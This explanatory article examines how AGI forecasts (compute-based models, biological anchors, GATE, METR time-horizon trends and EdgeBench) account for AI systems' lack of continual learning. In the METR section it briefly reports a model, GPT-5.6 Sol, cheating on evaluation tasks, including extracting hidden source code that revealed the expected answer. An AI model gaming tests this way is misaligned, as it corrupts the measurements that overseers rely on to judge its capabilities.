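# How AI timeline models and scenario forecasts treat the absence of continual learning

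## What is continual learning, and how can a forecast account for it?

Continual learning is the ability of an AI system to keep gaining lasting knowledge and skills while people are using it, efficiently and without losing earlier abilities. Human workers learn this way, and a new employee is usually far more useful in the sixth month than in the first week. Large language models, the text-trained neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly don't. Once developers have trained and released a model, the model itself stays the same, whatever users tell it.

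Many forecasts of advanced AI concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Much of that work depends on learning on the job, but few forecasts include an explicit position on when AI will be able to do this.

### Why models stop learning

A neural network's knowledge sits in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit in the network influences the next. Training adjusts those numbers until the network produces useful output, and after release they stay fixed. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer in the AI publication Transformer, explains that praise or correction in a chat doesn't change them. When Claude seems to remember a user, it is looking up text in a separate database. The article compares this to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body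 instead.

The main obstacle to continuously training a model is catastrophic forgetting. A network stores everything it has learned across the same weights, so an update that teaches it something new tends to overwrite something old. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. It persists in today's models, and there is some evidence that it is worse in larger language models. A second problem is that a day's work yields very little data to train on. According to *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay about managing without a breakthrough, training on so little data usually either makes the model forget or produces updates too small to be of much use. Developers also have a safety reason for caution, since hostile users could teach a constantly updating model to be racist.

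Developers therefore work around the fixed weights, most immediately through in-context learning. A model adapts to what is in its current session (instructions, documents, corrections, its own failed attempts) without any change to its weights. OpenAI's GPT-3 demonstrated this in 2020. Several models can now take in one to two million tokens, or word fragments, at once, and two million is about 25 novels. But everything a model learns this way disappears when the conversation ends, which *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* likens to amnesia.

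Written notes carry some of it over. Coding agents already keep files in which they or their users record lessons for later sessions, and retrieval software can fetch relevant passages from a much larger store. *Perspectives on continual learning*, a 2026 collection of survey answers and published opinions, includes an example from the policy writer Dean Ball. Ball says that when he gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a complex project, it looks through his earlier projects. It might find that a dataset caused trouble with a certain tool two months ago, and plan around the problem. Ball struggles to see why that isn't on-the-job learning.

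The slowest workaround is retraining. Developers can train a model further on a mixture of old and new data, which limits forgetting, or add a small set of extra weights on top of the frozen ones. Every few months they also release a new model with more knowledge than the last. These updates add lessons late and in large batches, which may not include what a particular firm's assistant has worked out. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that a firm that trains its own lessons into a model's weights must start again with each new release or stay one model behind.

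### What counts as continual learning

*Implications of continual learning for LLM agents*, a series of six posts that appeared on the forum LessWrong in 2026, defines continual learning in two parts. An agent is a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment, which is more or less a yes-or-no test. How effective a learner it is comes in degrees, and depends on whether the updates are constant, whether the agent gains useful knowledge and abilities from them efficiently, and whether it keeps the abilities it had. The updates can be to the weights, the context window, a memory store, the agent's tools, or its scaffold (the program that decides when to call the model and with what input). An agent with a notes file therefore counts as a continual learner, though a weak one.

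Other writers use the term only for learning that changes a model's weights. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, for example, supposes that nobody solves continual learning, and argues that context plus memory can replace it for most practical purposes. Under the broader definition, that combination would itself be a form of continual learning. Even readers given the broad definition can confuse the two. When the LessWrong series' writers surveyed a handful of AI safety researchers on an earlier wording of it, two comments took it to require changes to the weights.

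Suppose a company starts using an AI assistant in January to edit its videos. Every evening the assistant writes down the corrections it received, and every morning it reads the file. By June the file is long and the edits are better, but the model's weights haven't changed. On the weights-only reading, the assistant has learned nothing and lacks the ability to learn continually. On the broad reading, it has that ability, and the only question is how good it is. In his forecast of 2032, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses a test that ignores where the lessons are stored. He asks whether the assistant in its sixth month understands the channel and its audience as well as a human editor would by then. The assistant could pass this test without any change to its weights if its notes were good enough, and even if it failed, it would still count as a continual learner in the broad sense.

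Any date for "solving" continual learning is ambiguous in the same way. One respondent to the survey gave a 40% chance of widespread continual-learning agents within three years, but about 65% for working prototypes with some obstacles to wide use. The same person's estimate therefore differs by 25 percentage points depending on what counts as solved.

The broad definition seems the better one to keep, because its efficiency condition allows for the possibility that notes aren't enough. *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* argues that they aren't, at least for some purposes, because language models cope badly with many interrelated ideas in the context window. This limits how many new insights they can build on without a change to the weights. The argument rests on judgement, not measurement, but the observation behind it is hard to dismiss. AI agents collectively accumulate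 research experience far faster than any person does, yet they are still not as good at research from start to finish as capable people become after years of practice. Long context, written notes and frequent retraining are therefore best thought of as possible substitutes for efficient, lasting learning.

### How forecasters arrive at a date

There are a few kinds of AGI forecast. A compute-based model estimates how much computation AGI would take, often by comparison with the human brain, and projects when developers will have that much. Trend extrapolation projects a measured trend into the future, such as growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. A scenario describes one plausible path in detail, sometimes month by month. Other forecasts rely on judgement. A person weighs the arguments and estimates a date, and surveys and prediction markets collect many such estimates.

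Continual learning fits into some of these methods more easily than others. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that combines several methods, reviews the options in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). It mentions continual learning under "Intuition informed by arguments", beside common sense and original thinking, but not under the extrapolation of revenue, compute or benchmark scores. This makes sense because compute has units and a growth rate, while learning on the job has no agreed unit, so a modeller has nothing to extrapolate. A scenario writer can include it more easily, by choosing the month when the breakthrough happens.

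Most published dates are medians, meaning the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened by then. The range around a median can be very wide. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project put his median for the full automation of coding at an AI company at mid-2032, with a 10% chance that it would happen by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would happen after 2085.

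A median can also hide a serious worry about continual learning. If a forecaster adds a 20% chance that its absence will block AGI for decades, and changes nothing else, the new median is the 62.5th percentile of the old forecast (0.5 divided by 0.8), because the unblocked 80% of cases must supply half of the total probability. If the old forecast was fairly concentrated, the new median may be only a few years later, even though the late end of the range moves out by decades. Two people with similar medians can therefore disagree strongly about whether anything essential is missing.

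### The wider dispute over present methods

Disagreement about continual learning is part of a larger disagreement over whether scaling up existing deep learning systems with more computation and data is enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), or whether AGI needs fundamentally new approaches. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, calls this arguably the central disagreement in the field.

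People who think present methods suffice point to scaling laws, the regular relationships between computation, data and performance, which have held over several orders of magnitude. They see no principled reason for these to fail at any particular size, and they expect tools, retrieval and incremental improvements to fill the gaps. Their opponents reply that performance can keep improving predictably without producing abilities that current systems lack, such as causal reasoning or an internal model of the world. They add that developers may run out of good public text between 2026 and 2032. Some also doubt that current systems could invent the architectures that would replace them. If they are right, automating AI research wouldn't solve the problem.

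Sarma and colleagues attach rough dates to these camps. People confident in scaling expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s, those who think targeted innovations are needed expect it in the mid-2030s to 2040s, and those who think deep learning has fundamental limits expect it in the 2050s or later. These are idealised positions, not survey results. Language models drafted most of the review's text under the researchers' direction, and the researchers don't present it as a systematic review. They rate specific date predictions as a weak signal, because nobody has a track record on an event that hasn't happened. The UK government's AI Security Institute found the same split among experts in 2025, but it interviewed mostly people who think that scaling language models will be enough. Even so, it listed "insufficient adaptability" among the limitations of systems at the time.

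Continual learning doesn't belong neatly to either camp. Someone can believe in scaling because they expect bigger models with longer contexts to learn well on the job. The essay *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (October 2025) takes a position in between. It argues that continual learning, unlike the other missing abilities it discusses, needs a breakthrough, but probably an ordinary one that leaves the paradigm intact.

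### Four ways to treat the gap

What a forecaster does about continual learning comes down to one of four treatments.

- It is an explicit requirement. The milestone can't arrive before continual learning does, so any delay in the one passes straight through to the other. Patel's forecast works like this.
- It is assumed to arrive with other progress. The forecaster may agree that the ability is necessary, but expects the general advance of AI to deliver it in time. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project answered Patel in this way, on the grounds that automated research would bring such innovations forward.
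- Substitutes are assumed to suffice. Mowshowitz expects skill files and context to be "plenty good enough". The economist Samuel Hammond thinks there may be little to gain from anything more, so long as companies keep releasing smarter base models every few months. On this treatment a failure to solve continual learning costs no time unless the substitutes hit a ceiling.
- It is left out. The forecast has no variable for it and no event that corresponds to it.

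A forecast that leaves out continual learning may still depend on it. One example is revenue extrapolation, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* includes among its methods. Leading AI companies had revenue of around $20 billion a year in late 2025, growing about 4.1-fold annually. If that growth continued, their revenue would reach $100 trillion, most of the world's economic output, around the end of 2031. The calculation doesn't include any AI abilities, but customers would be unlikely to pay that much unless AI could do most jobs, including the many in which people get better with experience. Accepting the 2031 date therefore means assuming either that AI will learn on the job by then or that something else will work as well.

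Trends in capability have the same property. A line through several years of AI progress reflects both growing computation and the new ideas that kept it from flattening. Anyone who extends the line assumes that ideas of similar value will keep coming at a similar rate, and continual learning could be one of them. History gives this assumption some support. Kokotajlo describes the last ten years as a period in which AI overcame one supposed limitation after another. But two limitations seem especially plausible to him: the lack of continual learning and difficulty learning from little data. Sarma and colleagues also note that extrapolation assumes continuity and can't predict a plateau.

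The line may also measure tasks that never required learning on the job. It could then continue for years without continual learning, but would be little help in predicting when AI will be able to hold down a job for six months. To tell these cases apart, one can ask the forecaster whether the date would change if continual learning were certain not to arrive before 2045. If it would, the forecast depends on continual learning. Otherwise, the forecaster is relying on substitutes or has picked a milestone that doesn't need it.

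## Do forecasts based on computing power include it?

Compute-based models predict that AGI will arrive when the largest training runs use as much computation as the modeller thinks AGI requires. Three influential models work this way. None has a separate term for continual learning, though each has a place where it could be included.

The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a chip. Better algorithms get more out of each operation, so modellers count effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. The research organisation Epoch AI explains the idea in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. If a new technique reaches the same ability with half the computation, the same chips supply twice as much effective compute.

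GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson guesses that AGI would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is 10¹³ times as much. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, closing that gap takes about 23 years and AGI arrives in 2043. At 10.7-fold a year, it takes less than 13 years and AGI arrives around the end of 2032. Forecasters in the early 2020s assumed the slower rate, but according to the blogger Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), growth since then has been closer to the faster one.

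### Biological anchors

Nobody knows how much computation AGI needs, so Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, based the guesses in her model on biology in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). Her lowest "anchor" was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, and her highest was the total for all animal brains in evolutionary history. The anchors in between were estimates of the computation needed to train a neural network about as powerful as a brain. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, Cotra put 90% of her weight on the anchors and 10% on the possibility that all of them were much too low. According to her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), the model gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

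The lifetime anchor most resembles continual learning, because people learn all the time. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the first 30 years of life (about a billion seconds) come to 10²⁴ FLOP. But the anchor takes only this quantity from human learning. In the model, developers use the computation for a training run and the AI is then finished, so the forecast date doesn't depend on whether the AI can learn anything afterwards. Developers have also passed that total, since Davidson cited a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2023, and it didn't produce AGI. Perhaps the estimate for the brain is too low, much of the optimization happened earlier through evolution, or people learn in a way that present methods don't reproduce.

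The other candidate is the training horizon, which is how long a model must run for each example it learns from. (The time horizon, by contrast, is the length of task that a finished model can complete.) A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one learning to run a project might get no feedback on its plan for months. Longer horizons make training take much more computing power. Davidson estimates that a one-month horizon requires about 100,000 times as much as a ten-second horizon.

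A forecaster could use this parameter to include the computing power needed to train an AI to learn on the job. To produce an AI that becomes a good video editor over six months, developers might need to put it through many simulated six-month jobs, each of which would count as one example. But the parameter covers only training before release, so the forecast would be the same whether the released AI adapted by updating its weights or kept them fixed and relied on a very long context or good notes.

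Alexander doubts that AGI needs a horizon of years. He points out that many employees at AI companies may stay for less than a year, and that a chain of such people can still do valuable work. His argument seems right about planning but less convincing about learning, because each person in the chain spends months getting good at the job. An AI that couldn't learn on the job would have to rely on whatever its predecessors had written down.

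Cotra's model has four main components: the compute requirement with 2020 algorithms, algorithmic progress, the price of computation and spending on it. Continual learning, if the model includes it at all, is part of algorithmic progress. In a passage that Alexander quotes, she divides this into steady improvement and the chance of a "breakthrough" that makes an impossible training problem broadly feasible. Continual learning could be such a breakthrough. Her main evidence on the pace of progress, however, was a study of steady improvement in six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019, which found that the computation needed to match the earliest one fell 44-fold. This is very weak evidence about when a new kind of learning will be developed.

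### The share of tasks that AI can do

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model keeps Cotra's estimates of the compute requirement and adds the effect of AI on AI research. Partly for this reason, its median for AI that could automate all cognitive work was 2043, compared with 2053 for biological anchors. The model centres on a curve that links effective compute to the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform, weighted by their economic value in 2020. Davidson's best guess is that 10³² FLOP is enough for 20% of tasks and 10³⁶ for all of them.

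Jobs that take months to learn presumably come late on this curve, but Davidson doesn't say where. He does allow for some adaptation by employers. He counts a task as one that AI can "readily" perform if organisations could profitably make the necessary changes to their engineering and workflows within a year. A company could therefore spend months writing instructions and building tools for an AI that can't learn the job by itself, and the task would still count.

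But the curve always reaches 100%. Davidson assumes that AGI will come from improving and scaling up methods within the current paradigm, and that every algorithmic advance acts like extra computation. His requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP also allows for some invention, since he imagines giving the experts of 2020 that much computation and two to five years to experiment with it. If they would have solved continual learning in that time, the model already includes it. Otherwise, the requirement is too low, or no amount of computation would be enough.

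In *GATE* (2025), Ege Erdil, Andrei Potlogea and colleagues at Epoch AI put a similar curve inside a model of the world economy. It needs three numbers: the share of tasks that AI does at the start (f₀), the effective compute for full automation (T), and the number of orders of magnitude over which automation happens (Δ). Between the start of that range and T, the automated share at effective compute C is

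f(C) = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (1 − log₁₀(T/C) / Δ).

Suppose T is 10³⁶, Δ is 4 and f₀ is close to zero. At 10³⁴ FLOP, AI can do half of all tasks, and at 10³⁵ it can do three quarters. The last quarter requires ten times more compute, whatever those tasks involve. If they all require learning on the job, the curve implies that this much compute is enough for continual learning, even though no one has estimated how much it would take.

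Erdil and colleagues note that developers can update models after deployment, and that some systems even adjust their weights with each new piece of data. They set this continual learning aside so that they can treat training as a one-off cost that produces a copyable model, and use as a running cost. The number of "digital workers" on a task is the computation available for it divided by the computation one worker needs. That amount depends on the difficulty of the task and the size of the training run, so a digital bookkeeper gains nothing from a year of experience. The forecast does include "continuous training", but this means that developers keep adding computation to the largest training run, not that the bookkeeper learns from its work.

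Neither Davidson nor GATE models data as an input. This matters for continual learning because a particular job yields few examples to learn from, and more chips don't produce more.

### What would the gap cost in years?

These models could include continual learning by assuming that AGI is possible without it but requires more compute. If its absence multiplies the compute requirement by k, and effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, AGI is delayed by log k / log g years. The original requirement cancels out, so the delay is the same whether AGI would otherwise need 10³⁰ or 10³⁶ FLOP.

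The growth rate matters, and it was the early models' biggest error. Alexander cites a 2025 comparison by John Crox, who checked Davidson's inputs against Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and chip prices, but they expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, and it actually improved by about 200%. When Crox reran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's numbers, it predicted AGI in 2030.

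That rerun corrected the growth rate but not the compute requirement. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that the requirement is the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. It adds that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project praised her model but replaced her biological estimates with his own. The objection is fair, because even with the right growth rate, the 2030 date still depends on a guess about how much computation is enough.

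Even the new growth rate is open to dispute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three similar estimates: the necessary computation halves every eight months, a fourfold gain each year, and a threefold gain each year. These estimates could still share a bias. Analyses of past models tend to understate algorithmic progress if the developers with the best algorithms also use the most computation, and to overstate it if those developers use the least. The measured pace also differs by up to a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks.

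A fairly fast assumption is that computation grows 5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold, which makes g 15. The table compares this with the two earlier rates.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Delay if k = 10 | Delay if k = 1,000 | Delay if k = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-fold | 0.85 years | 2.6 years | 4.3 years |
| 10.7-fold | 1.0 years | 2.9 years | 4.9 years |
| 3.6-fold | 1.8 years | 5.4 years | 9.0 years |

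The last column is roughly the step from a ten-second training horizon to a one-month one. Even that step adds a delay of less than five years at recent growth rates, which helps to explain why people who think in terms of compute often worry so little about individual missing abilities. The bottom row is still relevant because physical computation alone has been growing about 3.6-fold a year, and only that growth would remain if algorithmic progress stopped. If investment in chips slowed as well, the delays would be even longer.

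In Davidson's own results, raising the requirement from 10³³ to 10³⁶ FLOP moves the date from 2038 to 2044, and another factor of 1,000 moves it to 2050. Each six-year delay is close to the 5.4 years in the bottom row, though the comparison isn't exact because he also widens the range over which automation happens.

### If more computation can't supply it

The formula assumes that a large enough training run with existing methods would make up for the missing ability. If the problem is the method itself, no value of k is correct. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, raised a general objection of this sort to biological anchors. He expected a paradigm shift that wouldn't fit under "algorithmic progress", much as people couldn't build an aeroplane in 1900 but could in 1920.

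Continual learning may be like this, since catastrophic forgetting has persisted as networks have grown. But in-context learning emerged as language models grew, without anyone designing it in, so scale might also produce other kinds of learning after training.

Defenders of compute-based models reply that algorithmic progress already includes new methods, so adding a delay for continual learning would count the same problem twice. The record so far supports them. Alexander finds no shift since 2020 that broke the trend in effective compute. The closest was the arrival, around 2024, of models that use more computation to reason before they answer, which he considers too small a change to count as a new paradigm.

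The problem with this reply is how researchers measure efficiency gains. They ask how much more computation the old method would have needed to match the new one, which works for a technique such as data filtering but not for an ability that the old method would never reach. Erdil and colleagues concede much of this, writing that a single index of effective compute can't separate ways of doing the same thing with less compute from breakthroughs that make new abilities possible, and that important thresholds could therefore come earlier or later than their model predicts. They leave the two combined because too little is known about how they relate. The benchmarks behind these measurements also mostly test models whose weights no longer change, so a smooth trend in the scores is weak evidence about learning on the job.

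If continual learning needs a new method, a forecast needs both the date when there will be enough computation and the date when the method will be discovered, and AGI can't arrive before the later one. If there is enough computation in 2030, a discovery in 2028 would cause no delay, but a discovery in 2036 would delay AGI by six years, however fast effective compute was growing. None of the three models includes an estimate of the discovery date. Yudkowsky didn't expect the need for new methods to delay AGI. He thought that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something better first.

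## Do task-length trends measure learning on the job?

Most task-length forecasts extend the trend in time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They don't depend on a guess about how much computation AGI needs. METR's measurements capture some learning, because a model often has to find out what works during a long task. But the model keeps nothing from one attempt to the next, so the measurements can't show whether it would get better at a job over successive tasks.

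### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long tasks take people. The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), used 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. One task that takes about an hour is writing a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples alone. The longest take up to 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and a task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.

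AI agents then tried each task about eight times, and every run counted as a success or a failure. For each model, the researchers fitted a logistic curve to the results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The fit finds the model's 50% time horizon, h, and a slope, β, which sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. METR gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, so that near-duplicates don't dominate (METR, 2026).

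The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve reaches 0.8, and it is usually four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of ten hours might therefore have an 80% horizon of two hours. Because the curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, that model would also have a 20% chance of completing a 50-hour task. Both horizons come from one fitted curve with only two adjustable numbers, so doing better on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon.

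The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days.

A 16-hour horizon means that the model has an even chance of completing tasks that take a person 16 hours. The model usually finishes them much sooner, so task-length trends don't measure how long an AI can work unattended.

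### The 2026 values and the 16-hour ceiling

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3 reached 110 minutes in early 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes later that year. Such estimates are very uncertain. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

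The essay *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast made when Opus 4.5 was the best model. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was a task length of 24 hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and reached about 12 hours, or about half the forecast median.

In January 2026, METR introduced a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the estimate for Opus 4.5 to 5 hours 20 minutes and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days (METR, 2026). In March it corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months.

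By then the models were becoming too capable for the test tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it could say only that the model's time horizon was at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above that length were unreliable. Long tasks are expensive to time, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It relied on estimates for the rest.

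Cheating makes the top of the range even harder to measure. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated runs that involved cheating.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update to METR's measurements, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models are still weaker on tasks that require judgement. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful.

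The growth rate is more reliable than any single time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% after allowing for uncertainty in the estimates of how long tasks take humans. A systematic error in those estimates could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

But one doubling can be much harder than another. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, while difficulty rose fairly steadily outside that range. So getting from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The existing data can't rule out that difficulty also rises unusually steeply somewhere above 16 hours, for example at the length where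 tasks begin to require a lot of learning.

### What the tests leave out

METR's tests remove most of what an employee would gain from experience. An agent now gets six independent runs at each task and carries nothing over between them, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A person who had failed a task five times would probably try something different on the sixth, but GPT-5 began each run with no record of the others.

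The tasks are also self-contained, so an agent doesn't need to remember an earlier conversation or know why a colleague wrote some code in an odd way. The people METR times generally get the same instructions as the agents, so they also lack background knowledge. METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors, and says its task lengths probably overestimate how long an expert would need in their everyday work.

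Kwa and colleagues measured this difference on a small set of changes that METR had needed to make to its own code, which the models hadn't seen in training. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make the changes as the people who maintain the code. AI agents given the same work did about as well as the contractors' times would have predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times would have. A time horizon is therefore best understood as a length of contractor time.

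On that basis, a 16-hour horizon corresponds to between 50 minutes and a little over 3 hours of a maintainer's work. The gap equals 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or about 9 to 17 months of progress at a four-month doubling time and 16 to 29 months at a seven-month one. This is the closest thing in METR's data to a measure of how much learning on the job matters, but it is rough because the sample was small and some of the gap may reflect skill. The gap should also shrink on longer tasks, because a contractor would get to know the code while working.

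Real work is also messier than METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether resources are limited, whether the problem is novel and whether the environment changes. Among tasks of similar length, models did worse on the messier ones. But performance improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. This counts against the idea that AI is advancing only on tidy problems, though the evidence is limited because even the messier tasks were scored automatically.

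OpenAI's *Research acceleration* has since estimated, using figures from the company's own research, that agents' success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Putting these figures into METR's formula, with the geometric midpoint for each range, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, or one doubling every five months. The calculation is crude, but it suggests that horizons on real research work are several times shorter than on METR's tasks and growing at a broadly similar rate.

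The writer Ramez Naam is less favourable in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He finds that, at 80% success, the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict, and that the gap is widening. Either way, the figures don't show how much of the shortfall comes from a lack of accumulated experience and how much from vague goals or awkward software.

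### Does a month-long task include a month of learning?

It might not matter that METR has no separate test of learning. A task that takes a person a month takes that long partly because the person has to read the code, find out which approaches fail and learn methods that the problem needs. An AI that completes the task must either learn the same things or manage without them. If so, the trend line can't reach one month until AI can do one or the other, and a forecast based on the trend already accounts for continual learning, even if the forecaster never mentions it.

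Kwa and colleagues use a version of this argument to explain why they chose one month as a target. New hires begin to finish onboarding and produce value after around a month, so an AI with a one-month horizon might learn the context of a job as an employee does. It could then do both isolated tasks and work that depends on context. They concede that onboarding can take anywhere from a few weeks to more than a year.

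Horizons already reflect some learning of this kind. In samples of failed runs that the researchers reviewed, GPT-4 had failed by repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of 31 cases, compared with 2 of 32 for o1, a later OpenAI model. METR also expects a typical long task to require an agent to build on what it has found out. In a complicated debugging job, for example, each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. METR wouldn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel.

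The argument is weaker if the long tasks in the test need little learning, which is likely given how developers build benchmarks. An experienced engineer might spend a month writing a large program to a clear specification, using almost entirely existing skills. METR's rule against divisible tasks wouldn't exclude such a project. Developers also need tasks they can describe completely and score automatically, which favours the large program over, say, taking on a neglected project from a colleague who has left.

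A model may already know what a person would have to learn for a task. For example, a contractor might spend a day reading the manual for software that appeared many times in the model's training data. That day counts toward the task's length, so the model gets credit for a task that is a day longer, although it learned nothing during the run.

METR itself is wary of interpreting horizons of months or years. Most human projects of that length involve collaboration, but none of its tasks included repeated interaction with a person. Its note gives the example of an AI with a three-year horizon, which might be able to replace someone on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or might be able to do the person's job with no supervision at all. The tests can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

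A more serious problem is that nothing carries over to the next task, however much learning each one requires. Suppose an AI with a one-month horizon edits videos for a channel. Before editing each video, it could study the channel's past work, comments and viewing figures to work out what the audience likes. A week later, it would have to study everything again. Agents are usually faster than people, so the repetition might be acceptable. But studying the records again wouldn't help with anything that nobody had recorded, such as the owner's reaction to an earlier draft or a trick the AI itself discovered last week.

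A long horizon can therefore make up for the lack of lasting learning when a newcomer could reconstruct the necessary context from the available records. Notes or a long context window would make that easier. In many jobs, a newcomer couldn't do this. Epoch AI points out that real-world tasks are bundled together and hard to separate, while METR's tasks are mostly closed-ended and need no additional context. For example, answering a customer's question on Monday may make an employee better at fixing the product on Thursday.

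### How performance rises with time spent

Plotting an agent's performance against its time on a single task shows learning more directly, because an agent that learns from its work should keep improving with extra hours.

RE-Bench, a 2024 set of research engineering problems that METR later included in its own tests, gave an early comparison of AI agents with human experts. With two hours for each problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts narrowly overtook the agents, and with 32 hours the experts scored about twice as high. People therefore gained more from extra time than the models of 2024 did, although the 32 hours were spread over separate attempts, so this wasn't a test of uninterrupted learning.

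Agents have improved a great deal since then. In July 2026 Seed, the AI research team of the Chinese company ByteDance, published *EdgeBench*, an analysis of roughly 38,000 hours of agents' work on 134 tasks. The tasks range from scientific modelling and software engineering to formal proofs, office work and games, and the recorded human effort averages 57 hours per task. Five models each made three independent 12-hour attempts at every task. An agent could test its work in its own workspace or submit it to a judge, which returned scores or comments based on hidden criteria. The researchers also scored the work at fixed intervals without showing the agent the results.

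Individual runs were erratic, with long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs and some regressions. Averaged over all the tasks, though, the scores closely followed a smooth curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

S(t) is the best score so far after t hours, S_max is the ceiling that the score approaches, t_mid is the time it takes to get halfway there, and β sets how abruptly the score rises. If t_mid were two hours and β were 1, an agent would reach 50% of its ceiling after 2 hours, 86% after 12 and 97% after 72, so most of the improvement would come in the first 12 hours.

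Curves fitted to the first six and a half hours accurately predicted the rest of the 12 hours. The same shape also fitted a smaller 72-hour experiment with two models and 18 tasks. That precision comes from averaging over many tasks, so it is little evidence about individual ones. Other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well.

A rising curve doesn't prove learning either, because S(t) is the best score so far and would go up even if an agent made random attempts and remembered none of them. *EdgeBench* reports better evidence: agents did better with continuous experience than with independent restarts, which means earlier work was helping later work. Longer context also improved retention. Among leading models released since September 2025, learning speed roughly doubled every three months.

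These results make it more plausible that horizons will keep growing even as tasks begin to require days of learning. But they don't answer the objection about carry-over, because the gains last for only one run. An agent that spends 12 hours mastering a game starts the next run without what it learned.

### From 16 hours to a work-month

Kwa and colleagues count a work-month as 167 hours. A 16-hour horizon must double about 3.4 times (log₂(167/16)) to reach that length, which takes about 14 months at a four-month doubling time and 24 months at seven. METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours in May 2026, so the horizon would reach a work-month in mid-2027 at the faster rate and spring 2028 at the slower one. The original study's central estimate was mid-2029, though it gave an even chance of 2027 or earlier if the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continued.

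*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's trend to a work-week, a work-month and a work-year in the same way. It describes the dates as extrapolations that hold only if the trend continues, not forecasts of when AI will replace software products. The table applies the two doubling times to those lengths and to six months of work, about the time Patel gives his imagined video editor to learn the job.

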